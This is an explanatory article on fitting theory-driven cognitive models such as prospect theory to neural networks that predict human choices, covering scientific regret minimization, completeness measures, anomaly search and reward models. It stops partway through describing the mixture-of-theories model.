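# Explaining neural predictors of human choice with theory-driven cognitive models

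## What is a neural predictor of choice, and what would it mean to explain one?

A neural predictor of choice is an artificial neural network trained on records of human decisions to predict which option people will choose. The options can be gambles, the two sides of a moral dilemma or two replies from a chatbot. With enough training data, these networks often predict people's choices better than theories from psychology and economics do. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) cites several studies with that result.

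The networks predict choices without explaining them. A theory-driven model of choice has few parts, and each has a psychological or economic meaning, such as the utility of a sum of money or the extra weight that people give to losses. *A neural network walks into a lab* (Ma and Peters, 2020) puts a typical cognitive model at one to ten parameters and a deep network at a thousand to a billion, with no labels to show what the network's parameters mean. It also repeats a common criticism that modelling people with networks replaces one black box (the mind) with another. One response is to fit a theory-driven model to the network's predictions and use the theory to explain them.

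### From values to choice probabilities

A choice problem is a set of options, described fully enough for a model to take the description as input. A choice probability, P(A), is the chance that a person from some population picks option A. Models have to output a probability because different people choose differently, and the same person can choose differently on different occasions. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), 25 graduate students put a cash value on the same six gambles in separate sessions some days apart, and the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

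Most theories work in two steps. They give each option a value, v, and then convert values into probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax choice rule, which goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's work of 1959:

P(A) = exp(v(A)) / (exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B)) + ... )

The sum below the line runs over every option on offer. With only two options, dividing top and bottom by exp(v(A)) gives

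P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It is a logistic function of the difference in value, so adding the same amount to both values changes nothing. Equal values give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Many models also multiply the values by a number that sets how deterministic people are. At zero they choose at random, and as the number grows they come to take the better option almost always.

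The rule makes the strong assumption that the odds of choosing A over B are exp(v(A) − v(B)), whatever other options are available. A third option can lower the probability of choosing each, but it can't change the ratio between them. A softmax over fixed values therefore cannot produce the context effects sometimes seen in real choices, where the other available options change how people value a given one.

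It also leaves open what goes on in the chooser's head. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, studied an older model in which each option's value fluctuates at random and the person takes whichever is highest at that moment. If the fluctuations follow a double exponential distribution, this model gives exactly Luce's probabilities. Yellott proved that other distributions also give them for choices between pairs, and that only experiments that also offer three options at a time can single out the double exponential. So more than one account of the underlying process can fit pairwise choices perfectly.

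### Three ways to value a gamble

The oldest theory of v says that a gamble is worth its average payoff. If outcome i pays x_i with probability p_i, the expected value is

v = Σ p_i x_i

Expected utility theory replaces the money by its subjective worth, u(x), because a second thousand dollars may matter less than the first:

v = Σ p_i u(x_i)

Prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1979, changes the probabilities as well. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point and replaces each probability by a decision weight, w(p):

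v = Σ w(p_i) u(x_i)

In the 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman used these forms:

u(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The numbers are medians over the same 25 students. An exponent below 1 means that each extra dollar counts for a little less. The 2.25 means that a loss weighs more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The curve w raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and high ones. (With several gains in one gamble, the 1992 theory applies w to the chance of doing at least this well and subtracts w of the chance of doing strictly better. For a gamble with a single prize that comes to w(p).)

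In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 77 people to choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. One in ten of them would play for real money. Another 81 people got the same choice with both probabilities divided by four, so they chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The value columns below apply the formulas above to these four options, with x^0.88 as the utility in both of the later theories.

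| Option | Expected value | Expected utility | Prospect theory | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain | 30.0 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 78% |
| 80% chance of $45 | 36.0 | 22.8 | 17.3 | 22% |
| 25% chance of $30 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 42% |
| 20% chance of $45 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 58% |

In the first problem, the gamble has the higher expected value, 36 versus 30, but most people chose the sure option. The utility function curves too gently to explain this choice without probability weighting. Because w(0.8) is about 0.61, lowering the probability from 100% to 80% reduces the gamble's weight by 39%. Lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight by only about 10%, so prospect theory predicts the majority's choice of the larger prize in the second problem.

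A more sharply curved utility function, with an exponent below about 0.55, could get the first problem right. But expected utility can't get both problems right with any utility function, because if u(30) is more than 0.8 × u(45), then 0.25 × u(30) is more than 0.2 × u(45). A theory explains a pattern of choices, in this sense, when it has a part that produces the pattern and could not produce the pattern without that part.

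The softmax rule turns these values into percentages. Scaling the values by 0.48 reproduces the 78% exactly, as expected when one free number is fitted to one percentage. The same scaling predicts a share of 31% for the 25% chance of $30, where the real share was 42%. The prediction is in the right direction but 11 points too low, using parameters from a different group of people a decade later.

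### How a network learns to predict choices

A neural predictor learns to predict choices from data, without a theory of v. For a pair of gambles, the input is the list of payoffs and probabilities. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions. It repeats this over several layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which serves as P(A). At the start the weights are arbitrary, and so are the predictions. The training program compares each prediction with what people chose and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, going through the data many times. Researchers judge the network by how well it predicts choices on problems they kept out of training.

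Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, did this for dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Each dilemma was described by 42 input numbers. The network was trained on 80% of the decisions and tested on the other 20%, over five different splits. It had more than 3,000 parameters, while the main theory they compared it with had 22. The theory gave a girl the same value whichever side of the road she was on, but the network could value her differently on each side. The network could also learn combinations of inputs that the theory had no term for, such as whether a dilemma set humans against animals or old people against young ones. Nobody can read these combinations directly from the network's unlabelled parameters, but much of its lead in accuracy seems to have come from them, because the gap shrank once the researchers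 added such contrasts to the theory.

### Reward models are neural predictors of choice

Companies that train chatbots use networks of this kind, which they call reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and paid workers mark which one they prefer, following the developers' guidelines. The reward model learns to give each response a score that agrees with those preferences. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model has learned about human preference, including any mistakes.

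To build one, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers typically take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, remove the part that predicts the next word and attach a layer that puts out a single number. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the score, r, in the place of v. The penalty for each comparison is

−log P(preferred over rejected), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

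Suppose the model scores two responses 2 and 1, which gives the first a 73% chance of being the worker's favourite. The penalty is 0.31 if the worker did prefer the first, and 1.31 if the worker preferred the second. Training adjusts the two scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the worker's actual choice, so the less likely choice changes them nearly three times as much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is the binary logit model, which economists have long fitted to consumers' choices.

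The formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 4.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and its effects in use, and not treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

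A reward model scores each response without seeing the alternative, so unlike a network that sees both options at once, it cannot represent context effects, however many parameters it has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry form, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that it doesn't matter who judged the responses. It adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. A reward model in effect combines a simple theory of choice with a very large network that assigns values to responses, and it is the network's valuation that needs explaining.

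### People, data and network

Suppose that a reward model consistently scores longer answers higher. "Why?" can be a question about three different things.

The question can be about the people. Perhaps they value detail and would still prefer longer answers under other instructions and with more time to read. It can also be about the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeler may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful. Alternatively, the better-informed answers in this collection may just happen to be longer. A dataset bias is a pattern that comes from how or from whom the data were collected and does not hold in other data on the same task. Finally, the question can be about the network, which may use length as a simple proxy for something else and may do so on prompts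 where no labeler would.

These three kinds of claim require different checks. Testing a claim about people requires new participants, or at least data collected in another way. To check a claim about the data, one can go back to the comparisons and count. Testing a claim about the network requires no human participants, only new inputs, such as the same answer with and without padding.

Even a network that matches its data perfectly can misdescribe the people in it. Suppose six of ten labelers firmly prefer one style of answer and the other four firmly prefer another. The reward model that fits them best scores the majority's style 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60% chance of choosing it. For a single person, that would be a mild preference, though all ten have firm ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes more generally that pooling comparisons from many evaluators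 does not recover a neutral human preference. The score depends on who was sampled and how the training combined their choices.

### What a probe is here

In research on neural networks, "probe" usually means a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce on the way to an answer. If the classifier can tell from those numbers whether, say, a sentence is in the past tense, then that information is present inside the network. Here, "probe" instead means a theory-driven model fitted to the network's outputs to explain them.

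Fitting a theory to a network is much like fitting it to people. The researcher picks a set of choice problems, runs the network on all of them, records the predicted probabilities (or, with a reward model, the gaps in score) and searches for the parameter values that bring the theory's predictions closest to those outputs. If the best-fitting weight on losses is 2.25, the network's outputs across those problems resemble those of a chooser who weighs losses more than twice as heavily as gains. Where the theory's predictions still differ from the network's outputs, the network is responding to something the theory leaves out.

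This kind of probe needs no access to the network's internals, and it can include a million questions because fatigue is not a limit. But it describes only behaviour. Yellott's result about pairwise choices applies to networks as well as people, and a network whose outputs fit prospect theory need not contain anything that corresponds to w.

### Noise ceiling and fidelity

No model can predict people perfectly. If 78% of people take the sure $30, a model that knows the problem but not the person does best by always guessing the sure $30, and it will be wrong 22% of the time. On the quartered version, the best guess is right 58% of the time, so a perfect theory would average about 68% over the two. This limit is the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach given that people's answers vary. Accuracy figures mean little without it, since a score of 67% here would be close to the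 best possible.

Researchers have to estimate the ceiling on predictive accuracy, and the estimate can be misleading. Agrawal and colleagues used a lookup table that predicted the majority choice for each dilemma. The table was right 80.4% of the time and their neural network 76.8%. But the table was scored on the same answers used to build it, while the network was tested on new ones. With only one respondent per dilemma, such a table would score 100%. The true ceiling is therefore probably somewhat below 80.4%, and the network is probably closer to it than the 3.6-point gap suggests.

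When a model predicts the share of people who choose an option, small samples make the target imprecise in a different way. One problem in the gambling data from *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) offers a choice between a gamble with a 95% chance of 26 and a 5% chance of losing 1, and a safer one with a 95% chance of 21 and a 5% chance of 23. Fifteen people chose the safer gamble 63% of the time, although its expected value is lower. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters and the 0.48 scaling from above predicts 62%. But the spread between the fifteen people implies a standard error of about 10 points, so the data can't distinguish that prediction from 55% or 70%.

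Fidelity measures how closely a probe reproduces the network, whereas the noise ceiling limits how well any model can predict people. If 78% of people choose the sure sum and the network predicts 70%, a probe that predicts 69% has higher fidelity than one that predicts 78%, even though the second probe predicts people better. Which probe is preferable depends on whether one wants to explain the people or the network. Fidelity has no comparable ceiling, because an ordinary trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so anything the probe fails to reproduce is structure it has missed.

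Fidelity can be low because no theory of the chosen form matches the network, or because one does and the search failed to find it. Reichman and colleagues show that this search can be hard. Suppose a buyer takes a car if it has at least a certain number of the features that matter to them, and a researcher wants to work out from past decisions which features those are. If the model can give each feature any weight, standard methods quickly find weights that fit the decisions. If each feature must either count or not count, which would make the model readable to a person, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. This result is about worst cases, and a theory with four parameters, like the one used above, is small enough to search thoroughly. The search becomes hard when the researcher must also discover which features belong in the theory.

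## Why fit a theory to a network's predictions instead of to people's choices?

Researchers can estimate a theory's parameters directly from people's choices, but a network helps them find what the theory is missing. Traditionally, they look for this by studying the largest raw residuals, the gaps between the theory's predictions and the observed choices. But in a dataset with thousands of problems, many of the largest gaps come from chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a neural predictor on the same choices and study the smoothed residuals, the gaps between the theory's predictions and the network's. They call this Scientific Regret Minimization (SRM) because it penalises a theory only for errors that a better model could have avoided.

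### The steps of SRM

The procedure, which they developed on driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, goes like this:

1. Collect choices on a large and varied set of problems.
2. Train a neural network on them, and check that it predicts held-out problems better than the theory does.
3. Fit the theory to the same choices.
4. Find the problems on which the theory and the network disagree most.
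5. Work out what those problems have in common, and add it to the theory as a new term.
6. Refit the theory and go back to step 4. Stop when the theory predicts about as well as the network.
7. Run experiments with new participants to test the effects that the new terms describe.

More familiar methods work badly at this scale. With millions of decisions, almost any term a researcher adds to a theory will be statistically significant, however little it improves the predictions. Trying every combination of inputs is also impractical, since the dilemmas allowed more than 11,000 three-way combinations.

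Step 5 needs a person, which Agrawal and colleagues consider an advantage because networks also learn patterns that don't belong in a theory. For example, networks trained on medical scans have picked up features specific to the hospital that took the scan. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) instead use a language model for this step in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. Their reference network is Centaur, a large model of human behaviour that *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* had already used for SRM.

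A similar procedure has worked well for simple two-player games. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) describes how she and Drew Fudenberg studied games where an algorithm predicted the players' choices correctly and the leading theory did not. The theory assumed that players make the best reply to an opponent who picks at random. In the games it got wrong, players were avoiding risky payoffs. Once the theory allowed for risk aversion, it predicted as well as the algorithm and continued to do well in new games. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a much larger case, in which researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves from the board game 4-in-a-row. The networks revealed systematic failures in a theory of how players plan ahead that the raw data alone had not.

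### The argument for smoothed residuals

For a choice problem x, let f(x) be the true share of the population who would choose option A. The theory predicts g(x) and the network predicts h(x). Researchers observe y, the share in their sample, which is the true share plus noise:

y = f + e, where e averages zero and has variance σ²

The raw residual is y − g, or (f − g) + e. Its square is (f − g)² + 2e(f − g) + e². The middle term averages out to zero, because the noise is unrelated to the theory's error. Writing E for the average over problems and samples, this leaves

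E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The raw residual therefore contains the theory's true error and the full noise variance. The smoothed residual is h − g, or (f − g) + (h − f), and squaring it gives

E[(h − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²]

Here the network's own squared error has replaced the noise, along with a cross term that depends on whether the network and the theory make related mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the smoothed residuals are the better guide when these two terms add up to less than the noise:

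2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²] < σ²

Suppose that 70% of people would choose a gamble and a theory predicts 60%. The theory's squared error is 0.10², or 0.010. If researchers test the theory against the choices of 15 people, sampling noise adds 0.7 × 0.3 / 15 = 0.014 to the expected squared error, which is more than the theory's own error. In 13% of such samples, eight or fewer people choose the gamble, so the prediction looks too high when it is actually too low. In another 15%, exactly nine people choose it and the prediction looks perfect. If the researchers instead test the theory against a network whose error is 0.04 and unrelated to the theory's, the network's error adds only 0.0016. They would need about 130 people per problem to reduce the sampling noise to that level.

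Researchers look first at a theory's largest misses, which are also the ones most distorted by noise. Suppose the true share of people who choose the gamble is 70% in each of 10,000 problems, and a theory predicts every share perfectly. With 15 people per problem, four or fewer would still choose the gamble in about seven problems, and the theory would appear to miss by at least 43 points on each of them. The largest miss due to chance grows with the number of problems.

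Agrawal and colleagues also checked the argument in a simulation where they knew the true function. They drew noisy points from a wavy curve, fitted a straight line as the theory, and trained a small network on the same points. Once there was enough data for the network's error to fall below the noise, the smoothed residuals followed the line's true errors more closely than the raw residuals did.

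The first equation also shows that estimating the theory's parameters doesn't require the network. The noise variance doesn't depend on the theory, so with enough data the parameter values that best fit people's choices also bring the theory closest to the truth. Noise is a problem for spotting a missing term, because someone has to read the residuals one by one and noise makes each of them unreliable. Fitting the theory to the network's predictions can make the parameter estimates worse, because the cross term depends on the theory and can pull its parameters towards the network's mistakes. So to explain people, it makes sense to estimate the theory from their choices and use the network to look for gaps in it. To explain the network itself, as with a reward model, one has to fit the theory to the network's outputs.

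### When the network repeats the theory's mistakes

The inequality is flawed because a network that copies the theory can satisfy it. If h = g everywhere, the cross term is −2E[(f − g)²] and the network's squared error is E[(f − g)²]. Their sum, −E[(f − g)²], is never more than zero, so the copy satisfies the inequality whenever there is any noise. But its smoothed residuals are all zero, so they provide no information about the theory.

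A perfect copy is an extreme case, and Agrawal and colleagues' practical test would detect it. They treat a dataset as large enough once the network predicts better than the theory, and a perfect copy can only predict as well as the theory. But a partial copy can pass both tests and still mislead. The table below extends the earlier example to many problems, each with a true share of 70%. The theory predicts 60% for half of them and 80% for the other half. One of the networks corrects only a fifth of the theory's error on each problem and has the same unrelated error of 0.04 as before.

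| What the theory is compared with | Amount added to the theory's squared error of 0.010 | Correlation with the theory's true errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of 15 people | +0.0140 | 0.65 |
| Network with unrelated errors | +0.0016 | 0.93 |
| Network that corrects a fifth of the theory's error | −0.0080 | 0.45 |
| Exact copy of the theory | −0.0100 | none |

The partial copy easily satisfies the inequality and predicts better than the theory, with a squared error of 0.008 against 0.010, but its smoothed residuals are a worse guide than the choices of 15 people. The inequality concerns the average size of the residuals, which can be small because the network shares the theory's mistakes. A network can also fail the inequality and still rank the theory's errors perfectly, as it would if it always missed the truth by as much as the theory did but in the opposite direction. The inequality is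 reliable when the network's errors are unrelated to the theory's.

Researchers can check for this without knowing the true shares. On problems that neither model was fitted to, they can correlate the smoothed residuals with the raw residuals, and correlate the raw residuals from two separate groups of 15 people with each other. If the first correlation is higher, the network is a better guide than 15 more people. In the example, the correlation between the two groups' residuals would be 0.42. The correlation between smoothed and raw residuals would be 0.60 for the network with unrelated errors and only 0.29 for the partial copy.

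Partial copying is a particular risk when researchers train a network on choices simulated from a theory before they train it on real ones. Ma and Peters describe this pretraining as a way to give a network useful starting assumptions. It can make the network more accurate when human data are scarce, but it can also make it less useful for finding a theory's faults. The network starts as a near copy of the theory and may keep the simulated answers where there are too few human choices to correct them. A small smoothed residual can then mean either that the theory is right or that too few people answered problems of that kind. Testing a different theory against the network doesn't solve this, because some of the residuals will then show only where the two theories disagree.

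Filipowicz, Harinen and colleagues (2021), in *Opening the Opaque-Box*, also used simulations to look for limitations of SRM, and proposed remedies.

### How much is the theory missing?

Before looking for a missing term, it helps to know how much there is to find. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure of this. A theory's completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a simple baseline that the theory delivers:

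completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

They applied it to data from 179 students in Zurich, who had put a cash value on each of 50 gambles. The baseline prediction was the gamble's expected value. They estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each gamble. This table was tested on answers that had not been used to build it, unlike the one in Agrawal and colleagues' accuracy comparison.

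| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes only 35% of the baseline's error, but almost all of the remaining error is disagreement between the students, which no rule based only on the gamble can predict. The gap between prospect theory and the lookup table is 1.8, smaller than the standard error on either figure, so there may be nothing left to find in these data. Expected utility does badly because its best-fitting exponent was 0.98, which makes it nearly the same as expected value.

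The same group asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips, and tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always guessing 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, and the best theory they tried reduced that to 0.2492. The lookup table only reduced it to 0.2441, so the theory's small improvement still makes it 14% complete, though that figure is rough because the standard errors are about as large as the improvement. A table based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips was 59% complete, which suggests that the number of heads matters in a way the theory doesn't capture.

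Completeness depends heavily on which problems researchers choose. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory of how people play unfamiliar games and found it 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where one move looked much better than the rest. Estimating the lowest achievable error with a lookup table also requires many answers to every problem. When there are too few, researchers can use a neural network's error instead, but a weak network makes the theory look more complete than it is. If a network had an error of 70 on the Zurich data, for example, prospect theory would be 108% complete.

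A theory can also score highly because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure called restrictiveness, which researchers calculate by testing how closely the theory can fit randomly generated artificial datasets. A score of 0 means that it can fit them all, and a score of 1 means that it fits them no better than the baseline. *Theory as data compression* (2026) notes that researchers must first define which artificial datasets are eligible. According to Liang, prospect theory scores only 0.28 on gambles with two outcomes, which makes its 95% completeness there less impressive. It is more restrictive for gambles with more outcomes, so a good fit on those would be better evidence. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead scores a theory on the whole range of predictions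 it allows, so a theory scores lower if many of its possible parameter values fit poorly.

All of these measures use a single kind of problem. Liang also describes a comparison of how well models of risky choice fitted to one dataset predict another. The machine learning models predicted better within a dataset, but the economic theories predicted better across datasets, especially when the gambles differed. A theory that is less complete than a network may therefore be the better choice for new kinds of problems.

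### Building the theory into the network

A completeness of 60% shows that something is wrong with a theory, but not which part. Prospect theory, for example, consists of a formula and particular curves for the utilities, u, and the decision weights, w. Either the formula or the curves could cause a poor fit.

Researchers can test whether a theory's formula or its usual curves are wrong by building the formula into a neural network. Small networks learn the curves u and w in whatever shape fits the choices best, and a fixed final stage combines them as the theory requires. If an unconstrained network still predicts much better, given enough data to train both, the formula has to change, because no other curves would close the gap. If the constrained network does just as well, the formula was adequate and the usual curves were wrong. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues built a hierarchy of such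 networks for choices between gambles.

The constraint can take other forms. Liang describes a design for predicting play in games in which relabelling the moves only relabels the predictions. Another design uses a network to estimate each person's parameters from their characteristics, then feeds those parameters into a fixed economic model, so people can differ while the theory's structure stays the same.

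Theory can also guide the choice of a model's inputs. In one project that Liang reports, researchers first predicted choices between gambles from the payoffs and probabilities alone. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in expected value, reduced the squared error by over 70%. Adding 13 features from psychological research, including measures of regret, removed 37% of the remaining error. In principle, a flexible enough algorithm could have learned all these features from the payoffs and probabilities, but it would have needed much more data.

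A network with a theory inside is only as easy to interpret as the parts it learns. Anyone can plot the curves u and w, since each takes one number and returns another, but not the part that a reward model learns, which takes a whole conversation as input. Free curves also make a theory more flexible than the usual equations do, and Liang suggests measuring how much restrictiveness the theory loses in exchange for better predictions.

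### Searching for problems that a theory cannot handle

SRM looks for disagreements among problems that people have already answered. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) search for new problems like the Allais paradox, a pair that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Someone who takes the certain million and then the chance of $5 million has contradicted expected utility theory, whatever their utility function. Mullainathan and Rambachan call a minimal set of choices that a theory can't accommodate an anomaly.

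Calling an error an anomaly requires more than a large residual, because no parameter values can fix an anomaly. A theory can miss badly on one problem because its parameters are off, and refitting may fix that.

They search in two ways. The first is a game between a "falsifier" and the theory. The falsifier generates a set of problems, and the network predicts which choice people would make on each. They then fit the theory by finding the utility function that best matches those predictions. The falsifier slightly adjusts the payoffs and probabilities in whatever direction makes the fit worse, and this cycle repeats many times. The second method starts from one problem and changes it gradually until the network's prediction flips, using only changes that, under expected utility theory, would not alter the choice for any utility function. Finally, the researchers check that no increasing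 utility function can explain the predicted choices they have found.

They first tried this on simulated choosers who followed prospect theory, and recovered known anomalies. They then trained a network with 2,273 parameters on 8,831 problems from the gambling data of Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues. One pair of problems that the search produced from this network looks like this:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
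|---|---|---|
| Problem A | $4.63 for certain | 15% chance of $4.30, 61% of $6.17, 24% of $8.51 |
| Problem B | 30% chance of $4.63, 67% of $5.04, 3% of $5.81 | 36% chance of $4.30, 36% of $6.17, 28% of $8.51 |

The network predicts that most people would choose the safer option in problem A and the riskier one in problem B. But the safer option is better in B than in A, since it never pays less than $4.63, and the riskier option's expected value falls from $6.45 in A to $6.15 in B. No increasing utility function can produce both choices. Choosing the certain $4.63 in A implies that an increase from $4.30 to $8.51 adds at most about 1.6 times as much utility as an increase from $4.30 to $6.17. Also choosing the riskier option in B implies that the first increase adds more than six times as much utility as the second.

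For gambles with two payoffs, the search found 881 anomalies. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would choose a dominated gamble, meaning one that is no better than the alternative in any respect and worse in at least one. Such choices occur on 14% of problems in the training data. In another 36, raising the chance of the worst payoff in both gambles reverses the choice, as in the $30 and $45 problems from the previous section. The remaining 92 fall into two categories that Mullainathan and Rambachan believe nobody had described before. In 72 of these, improving the gamble a person prefers and worsening the other makes the person switch to the worsened one. For gambles with three payoffs, the search found another 1,982 anomalies, 1,634 of them choices of dominated gambles.

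Mullainathan and Rambachan then tested 60 of the anomalies on about 1,050 new participants, who could win real money. They left out the dominated gambles, which made up most of what the search had found. For the types of anomaly with a reported pooled rate, between 7% and 11% of answers contradicted expected utility theory. That is somewhat below the 13.7% median they cite for the Allais paradox in experiments with real money. The rate was significantly above zero for 48 of the 60 individual anomalies.

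A rate above zero is weak evidence against expected utility theory, however, because a participant who follows the theory but sometimes clicks on the wrong option will also produce contradictions. Someone who answered both problems of a pair at random would produce the predicted reversal a quarter of the time. Mullainathan and Rambachan estimated how often participants would have to slip to account for the results, and the typical figure was between 4.5% and 13.7% of choices, depending on the category. Slips at that rate are plausible, so expected utility theory with occasional mistakes could still explain most of these anomalies, though a few would require mistakes on nearly 20% of choices. The same doubt applies to some of the classic results. In one recent experiment that they cite, 15.6% of participants showed the usual reversal when the researchers scaled down both probabilities, as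 in the $30 and $45 problems, but 12.9% showed the opposite one.

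## What have theories revealed about networks that predict choices between gambles?

The network that Mullainathan and Rambachan searched for anomalies was trained on choices13k, a dataset of human choices between gambles. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, which contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, while earlier datasets had fewer than 300 problems. Participants worked online, and each answered 20 problems for $0.75 plus 10% of their winnings on one problem picked at random. On 16 of the 20 problems, they saw what their choices had paid. The researchers dropped anyone who picked the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time, which left about 16 people per problem.

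In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used 9,831 of these problems to find out which assumptions make existing theories predict less accurately. They trained each model on about 9,000 problems, tested it on the remaining thousand or so, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

### Relaxing one assumption at a time

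The models form a hierarchy. Each level drops an assumption of the previous one, and a neural network learns whatever the theory does not specify.

| Model | Value of gamble A | What it can newly represent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ x_i p_i | | Starting point |
| Neural expected utility | Σ u(x_i) p_i | Subjective worth of money | 81.41% correct |
| Neural prospect theory | Σ u(x_i) w(p_i) | Subjective weight of probabilities | 82.33% correct |
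| Value-based network | f(A's payoffs and probabilities) | Any interplay within a gamble | Larger gain than in the step before |
| Context-dependent network | No separate value; P(A) comes from both gambles together | Influence of one gamble on the other | 84.81% correct, the largest gain |

A prediction counts as correct if the model and the majority of participants favour the same gamble. Raising accuracy from 82.33% to 84.81% therefore means predicting about 25 more problems correctly in every thousand. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable. If 55% of a population prefers gamble A and 15 people choose once each, a majority will choose B in 35% of samples. Peterson and colleagues mainly compared the models by the squared error of the predicted shares of participants choosing each gamble, which also reflects how far off each prediction is.

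The learned utility curve looks much like those economists had proposed. It flattens as the sums grow and has a different shape for losses than for gains. It also predicted choices better than any of the classic formulas, and the network needed only a quarter of the data to learn it. Since the network could have learned almost any curve, its score of 81.41% is probably close to the most that expected utility theory can achieve on these problems.

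The learned probability weights exaggerate low and medium probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues also tested the 1992 version of the theory, which applies the weights cumulatively. It did slightly worse than the simpler version on the full dataset but better on small amounts of data, which may be why it became popular. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory.

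The value-based network can combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but it must give each gamble its own value. Reward models have the same form. Because each gamble has its own value, the predictions for different pairs constrain one another. If the network predicts that 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the two differences in value are both 1, so it must predict that 88% prefer A to C. The context-dependent network can predict any share for A over C, and removing this constraint brought the largest gain in the hierarchy.

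### Where the gain comes from

To find out which part of the context mattered, Peterson and colleagues returned to the formula of prospect theory and let its curves depend on additional information:

V(A) = Σ u(x_i, c1) w(p_i, c2)

Here c1 and c2 can contain payoffs and probabilities from either gamble. Predictions improved only marginally when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but markedly when it could also depend on the payoffs in the competing gamble. Letting the probability weights depend on the probabilities in both gambles added little more. Peterson and colleagues conclude that people largely multiply each payoff's utility by its probability weight and add up the results, as prospect theory assumes, but that a payoff's utility depends on the other payoffs available.

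A model in which people revalue payoffs according to what is on offer can make exactly the same predictions as one in which they find some pairs of gambles easier to compare. If the payoffs on offer scale up every utility in a problem by the same factor, the difference in value grows by that factor too, which under the softmax rule is equivalent to people choosing more consistently. The hierarchy shows that separate values with a fixed level of consistency are not enough to explain the choices, but it can't fully distinguish between these two explanations. How consistently people choose also depends on the dataset, and *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* attributes extra decision noise to choices13k.

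### The mixture of theories

The context-dependent network predicts well but doesn't explain much, so Peterson and colleagues used it to build a simpler theory. As in SRM, they looked for the problems on which the network differed most from an existing theory, in this case expected utility. Two types of problem stood out. One pits likely losses against high uncertainty, and the other contains a dominated gamble, which here means a gamble whose outcomes are all worse than every outcome of the other.

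An example shows why dominated gambles cause trouble. Suppose people choose between 1 for certain and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 23% and 2 otherwise. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters and the 0.48 scaling used earlier predicts that only 67% would take the gamble, because the sums and the difference in value between the options are both small. But anyone who notices that even the gamble's worst payoff is more than 1 has no reason to turn the gamble down.

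The new model, called the mixture of theories, has three main parts:

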